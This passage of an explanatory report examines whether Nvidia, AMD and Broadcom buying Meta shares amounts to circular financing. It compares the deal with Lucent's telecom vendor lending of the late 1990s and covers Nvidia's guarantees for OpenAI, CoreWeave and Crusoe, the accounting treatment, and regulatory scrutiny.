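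Investors who see the $4 billion may mistake it for independent demand and pay more for the chipmaker's stock. Other companies may build factories and power stations to meet the same demand. The chipmaker also becomes more vulnerable to a downturn, because its sales and the value of its investments would fall together. An analyst quoted in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) called Nvidia "double exposed" for this reason. Nvidia's spending on AI companies' stock had grown almost twelvefold in a year.

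Chipmakers have a strong incentive to make these investments. *NVIDIA, the Circle at Work* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that a $2.5 billion Nvidia investment tied to an order for a gigawatt of equipment would bring in 9.7 times that amount in gross profit, which implies sales of roughly $32 billion. On those figures, Nvidia would make back more than it invested even if the shares became worthless and the customer bought only an eighth of what it had promised. However, the calculation assumes that the customer would have bought nothing without the investment. If the customer would have bought the equipment anyway, Nvidia gains only whatever the shares earn.

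The journalist David Dayen, one of the harshest critics, compared customers' chip purchases to bank deposits, which Nvidia then lends against (*The Bank of Nvidia*, 2026).

### The telecom lending of the late 1990s

In September 2026, The Economist compared Nvidia's support for its customers with the loans that telecom equipment makers gave theirs in the late 1990s. New US phone and internet companies were then building networks much faster than their revenue could pay for. By autumn 2000, Lucent, the largest American maker of telecom equipment, had committed about $8.1 billion to financing its customers, or roughly 24% of its annual revenue of $33.8 billion.

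One of those customers was Winstar, which was building a wireless broadband network. In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. When Lucent refused to advance another $90 million in 2001, Winstar filed for bankruptcy, owing Lucent about $700 million. In 2009, a US appeals court upheld a finding that Lucent had pushed Winstar to buy equipment before it was needed, to raise Lucent's revenue.

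Many other young telecom companies failed in the same period, and the surviving ones cut their orders. Lucent therefore lost money on its loans just as its sales collapsed. Its annual revenue had fallen to about $8.5 billion by 2003, although some of the drop came from spinning off divisions.

Winstar could not have bought nearly as much equipment without Lucent's money. Whether the precedent applies to Meta depends on whether Meta could buy nearly as many chips without the chipmakers' money.

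### Would Meta have bought fewer chips?

The suppliers' $5 billion would cover about 13 days of Meta's capital expenditure in 2026. The purchases are also small compared with what each supplier probably sells to Meta:

| Supplier | Planned share purchase | Estimated sales to Meta | Share purchase as a percentage of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $3 billion | $42 billion a year | 7% |
| AMD | $1 billion | $20 billion for the first gigawatt | 5% |
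| Broadcom | $1 billion (inferred) | $10 billion for the first gigawatt | 10% |

These sales figures are rough. Nvidia's assumes Meta still accounts for 9% of its revenue, as it did in February, and revenue stays at the latest quarter's $115.8 billion. AMD's is based on the reported price of a Helios rack. Broadcom's is half of AMD's, because neither Broadcom nor Meta has given a price for the MTIA chips.

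Meta had raised or saved much larger sums by other means. According to *Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it spent $26.2 billion buying back its own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026. It also borrowed $24.9 billion. Over those nine months its operations still brought in $13.9 billion more than its capital expenditure, and it could have covered another $5 billion from its savings or with a slightly larger bond.

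Other investors ordered several times as many shares as Meta was selling. Even if the suppliers' interest encouraged some of those orders, it was probably worth little to Meta. If Meta had needed to sell the 40 million shares for 1% less without the suppliers, it would have raised $250 million less, which is under 0.2% of its capital expenditure for the year.

The timing of the orders is also evidence against the charge. Meta made its firm commitments to AMD and Nvidia in February and to Broadcom in April, at least six months before it sold any shares. Nvidia's October announcement gave no quantities, although 24/7 Wall St. wrote that the investment "locks in demand" for Nvidia's next generation of equipment.

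Neither Nvidia nor AMD has disclosed an order that depended on its buying Meta shares. Each did announce its share purchase together with its wider partnership, so the same executives may well have discussed both. Supply contracts are mostly secret, so a private understanding is possible. But since Meta could sell the shares to others at about the same price, it had little reason to give a supplier much in return for buying them.

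Nvidia may be financing Meta more through its payment terms than through the shares. On 25 October, customers owed Nvidia $81.0 billion for products, up from $63.1 billion three months earlier. *NVIDIA, the Circle Draws In* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) linked the rise to longer payment terms for customers with investment-grade credit ratings. Meta has such a rating, but it is unclear whether it received the longer terms. If Nvidia gave Meta an extra 30 days to pay, at the sales estimated above, it would be lending Meta about $3.4 billion at any time, more than its share purchase. Meta would also benefit immediately, whereas it may not be paid for the Class A shares until November 2027.

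AMD's warrant, which works as a rebate on chips, finances its own sales much more than its share purchase does. Cape Fear Advisors noted in October that only the warrant involved a concession to Meta. The suppliers had offered to buy the new shares at the public price.

### Customers that depend on their suppliers

#### OpenAI

In September 2025, Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round in February 2026. Its largest commitment to OpenAI is now a set of guarantees capped at $105 billion.

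The guarantees cover a campus of about 4.25 gigawatts in Pike County, Ohio. The developer SB Energy is building it, and OpenAI will lease the buildings to run Nvidia equipment. Cape Fear Advisors set out the terms from Nvidia's filings:

- Each building has its own guarantee, which takes effect when OpenAI's lease on it begins. Nvidia expects the first in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028.
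- Nvidia pays only if OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying rent. It then covers the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and what the landlord can recover from a new tenant or a sale.
- OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays.
- Nvidia's exposure declines over each 20-year lease as OpenAI pays rent.
- The guarantees end early in certain cases, including if OpenAI obtains a good enough credit rating. Nvidia has blacked out the rating required.

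Nvidia has not had to pay anything so far, and a default would probably cost it much less than the maximum. To account for the guarantees, the credit rating agency S&P plans to add $4.2 billion to its measure of Nvidia's debt in the 2029 financial year, rising to about $37.7 billion in 2032. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia, but this gives little protection because OpenAI would most likely be out of money if Nvidia had to pay.

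These guarantees fit the charge of circular financing better than the Meta purchase does, even though Nvidia gives OpenAI no cash under them. A landlord building for a tenant without a strong credit rating takes a large risk, and may not build unless someone with better credit shares it. Nvidia took on part of that risk for a campus that will be filled with its own products.

Meta, by contrast, uses its own credit to support its landlords and doesn't need Nvidia's. Cape Fear Advisors found that Meta guarantees the value of data centres that two of its joint ventures are building, up to $41.4 billion.

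#### Crusoe and CoreWeave

AMD has made a similar arrangement on a much smaller scale with Crusoe, a company that builds and operates AI data centres. Press reports in February 2026 described a loan of about $300 million from Goldman Sachs for Crusoe to buy AMD's chips. AMD guaranteed the loan and reportedly agreed to rent the chips itself if Crusoe could not find enough customers for them. Without that promise, a lender would have had to judge the demand for AMD's GPUs, which had a much shorter record in rental data centres than Nvidia's, so the guarantee probably helped AMD make a sale.

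Some of these customers rely heavily on outside money. In the first half of 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out computers with Nvidia GPUs, raised about $20 billion from lenders and investors and billed its customers less than $5 billion, according to *Circular Financing, and One Company in the Middle of It* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Its working machines earned about 9.0% a year in cash on the money invested in them, while its newest debt cost 9.12%. Nvidia bought $2.0 billion of CoreWeave's stock. If the other investors lost confidence, CoreWeave would soon have to stop buying GPUs.

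The same analysis proposes checking whether anyone outside the circle sets the share price. Outsiders clearly set Meta's, because investors trade the stock every day. If the three suppliers bought no more than $5 billion of the new Class A shares, other buyers took at least four-fifths of them. A private company's share price is harder to trust, since a supplier may be one of the few large investors in the funding round that set it.

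#### Lenders' treatment of strong and weak customers

In August 2026, Nvidia announced partnerships with six investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI computing. It reportedly offered to cover up to 25% of each deal's value. By mid-November the partnerships had closed no loans, and lenders were reportedly asking Nvidia for more protection. Yet in October four of the six firms had agreed to take part in SpaceX's $40 billion lease, relying mainly on SpaceX's own credit.

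Lenders apparently see a large difference between customers that can pay and customers that need Nvidia's backing. Meta, like SpaceX, is in the first group, even after October's nervousness about its debt.

Nvidia's revenue from the second group is difficult to estimate. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reported that the largest cloud and internet companies, a group that would normally include Meta, bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter, about 71% more than a year earlier. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Supplier money is most likely to have raised sales among the AI clouds, but most businesses in that group may have received none. But some of the largest companies' purchases serve OpenAI, which rents computing capacity from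 them.

### How a stake in a customer appears in the accounts

When a company buys a customer's listed shares at the market price, it exchanges cash for an asset of equal value. It records the shares as an investment and adjusts their value to the market price each quarter. The purchase doesn't change its revenue. The suppliers paid $625 per Meta share, slightly less than the latest market price, so they will very probably account for the shares this way.

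The accounting treatment changes if a supplier overpays for a customer's shares. Suppose a chipmaker pays $1 billion for shares worth only $700 million in a private company, and that company orders $5 billion of chips. The extra $300 million looks like a discount on the chips. US accounting rules treat it as a payment to the customer, so the chipmaker has to report $4.7 billion of revenue instead of $5 billion. It is hard to establish that the shares were worth $700 million. Auditors can look up Meta's share price, but for a private AI company they may have to rely on its latest funding round.

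Customers can also give equity to chipmakers. Cape Fear Advisors described how IREN, a data-centre company, gave Nvidia rights over 30 million IREN shares, worth $793.4 million at the time. IREN added that amount to the recorded cost of the GPUs it bought from Nvidia, in effect paying more for them than the cash price.

Even correct accounting can mislead investors. In the start-up example above, the $4 billion of chip sales counts as revenue and adds $3 billion to operating profit, the figure many investors watch most closely. If the shares later become worthless, the $4 billion loss appears below operating profit, with other investment gains and losses. An investor has to read both parts of the accounts to see that the chipmaker lost money overall. Cape Fear Advisors has pointed out that Nvidia's investments in customers do not reduce its operating profit.

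Nvidia does disclose most of the amounts. Cape Fear Advisors compared its position at the end of two successive quarters:

| Billions of dollars | 26 July 2026 | 25 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised purchases of other companies' stock | 25 | 20 |
| Commitments to smaller AI cloud companies | 36 | 32 |
| Guarantees, at their maximum | 108.5 | 118.0 |
| Money owed by customers | 63.1 | 81.0 |
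| Nvidia's own leases and cloud services | 74 | 102 |

The amount in the first row fell because Nvidia completed $15.4 billion of investments during the quarter. The table covers a period before the Meta purchase. These figures show how much support Nvidia gives in total, but not which sales depended on it.

AMD discloses the quarterly cost of its warrants. According to Cape Fear Advisors, AMD and Nvidia record some of their support for customers as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether a third party pays its debts. Changes in that value appear outside operating profit.

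### Why the suppliers bought the shares

Nvidia presented its investment as part of a joint effort to make the Muse models faster to train and run, "reflecting popular demand for useful AI agents". AMD also announced its purchase as part of a closer partnership. These are reasons to work with Meta, but the companies had already done that for years without owning its shares.

In *NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom May Invest in Meta, Their Own Biggest Customer*, Jadeja (2026) asked whether the purchases showed confidence in Meta's spending or something more calculated. Both are possible, and neither requires the suppliers to have believed that buying shares would bring extra orders.

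The purchase was a cheap favour to an important customer. A supplier that buys a heavily traded stock at the market price gives up very little, because it can normally resell the shares at any time. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in its latest quarter, so even if its Meta shares became worthless, about $4 billion of additional sales would cover the loss, roughly five weeks of its estimated sales to Meta.

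Meta may also have had more power over its suppliers than critics of circular financing assume. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom compete for Meta's spending, so if Meta asked each of them to support the offering, none would have wanted to be the only one to refuse. The purchases would then be closer to a courtesy that a large customer can expect than to a scheme by the suppliers to create demand. There is no public account of who suggested the purchases.

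Defenders of these arrangements argue more broadly that chipmakers know their customers' plans better than most investors do and have more cash than they can use in their own businesses. New data centres take years to earn back their cost, and an investment can support a promising customer during that time. This is a reasonable case for funding a young company, but it explains less about the investment in Meta, which could raise $37.5 billion in a day.

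### What a fall in AI spending would do

If Meta cut its purchases from Nvidia by a quarter for a year, Nvidia would lose about $10.4 billion of revenue and $7.8 billion of gross profit, based on the sales estimated earlier. If Meta's stock also fell by 40%, Nvidia's Meta shares would lose $1.2 billion in value, much less than the lost gross profit.

The chipmakers might not lose sales to Meta and money on its shares at the same time. When Meta lowered its forecast for capital expenditure in February 2023, its stock rose by 23% the next day, though it had also announced better results than expected and a $40 billion share buyback. Meta's advertising business would still make money without further AI spending, and shareholders could welcome the cash that a cut would save. CoreWeave or OpenAI would have much less other income to rely on if demand for AI computing dropped.

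Nvidia's total exposure is a bigger concern. Osmonbekov reported that it put $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in nine months, nearly as much as it spent buying back its own shares. Its promised investments, commitments to smaller AI clouds and guarantees add up to another $170 billion. That is about 37% of its annual revenue at the latest quarter's rate, compared with Lucent's 24% in 2000.

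This comparison exaggerates the danger, because $105 billion of the total is the ceiling on the Ohio guarantees, none of which has taken effect. Without them the figure is about 14%. But Nvidia has also made large commitments to its suppliers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts these at $390 billion, out of $540 billion in total commitments to suppliers and customers. If orders fell, Nvidia could have to pay for components it no longer needed while its customers' shares lost value and some of its guarantees came due. Nvidia is very profitable and could absorb large losses, while Lucent had a much weaker business to support its loans.

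AMD is exposed in fewer places, but it is a smaller company. Its $1 billion purchase of Meta shares and its possible investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic would together equal about 11% of its annual revenue at the latest quarter's rate. Meta and Anthropic are both expected to buy large numbers of the same generation of AMD GPUs. If those chips disappointed, AMD could lose orders from both, though the value of its Meta shares would depend mostly on other things.

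Nvidia seems to have become more cautious since it agreed to buy the Meta shares. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that it was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments, and guarantees". The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors saw signs of the same change in Nvidia's figures. Nvidia's outstanding promises to buy stock had fallen, and it now supported smaller AI clouds only after they had arranged financing and their equipment was working. Cape Fear Advisors expected these limits to shrink the weaker part of the industry gradually rather than cause a collapse.

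### Regulators and auditors

By early December, no regulator had publicly questioned the suppliers' purchases of Meta's shares. However, AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had opened an early-stage inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. Journalists could not establish what the inquiry was about, but they noted that Nvidia had changed how it reports sales by country, which removed Singapore from its figures. The inquiry may end without charges, and nothing so far connects it to Nvidia's investments in customers.

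On 4 December, Nvidia announced that its full quarterly report would be late because it had found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) explained that senior managers had failed to report personal relationships that company policies required them to disclose, including some with people who had worked for Nvidia's customers. Investors can no longer rely on the earlier opinion of Nvidia's auditor, PwC, that these controls were sound.

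According to *The Nvidia hangover* (Peck, 2026), the weaknesses had not caused errors in earlier accounts, but Nvidia warned that they could allow a serious error to go unnoticed. Francine McKenna, a former auditor, told Peck that a relationship with a customer matters to the accounts because it can involve conflicts of interest or favours. None of the relationships reported so far involved Meta, but the episode makes it harder to take Nvidia's dealings with its other customers on trust. A company that invests in its customers relies heavily on good controls to keep each investment separate from each sale.

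Dayen wants Congress to examine the risks of Nvidia funding its own customers. He argued in *Will Democrats Broaden the Nvidia Probe?* (Dayen, 2026) that lawmakers had neglected these risks and concentrated on chip smuggling. The piece was published on the day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee.

Nvidia's delayed report, which it had until 9 December to file, may contain some of the missing details. These reports describe a company's investments and guarantees more fully than a results announcement does.
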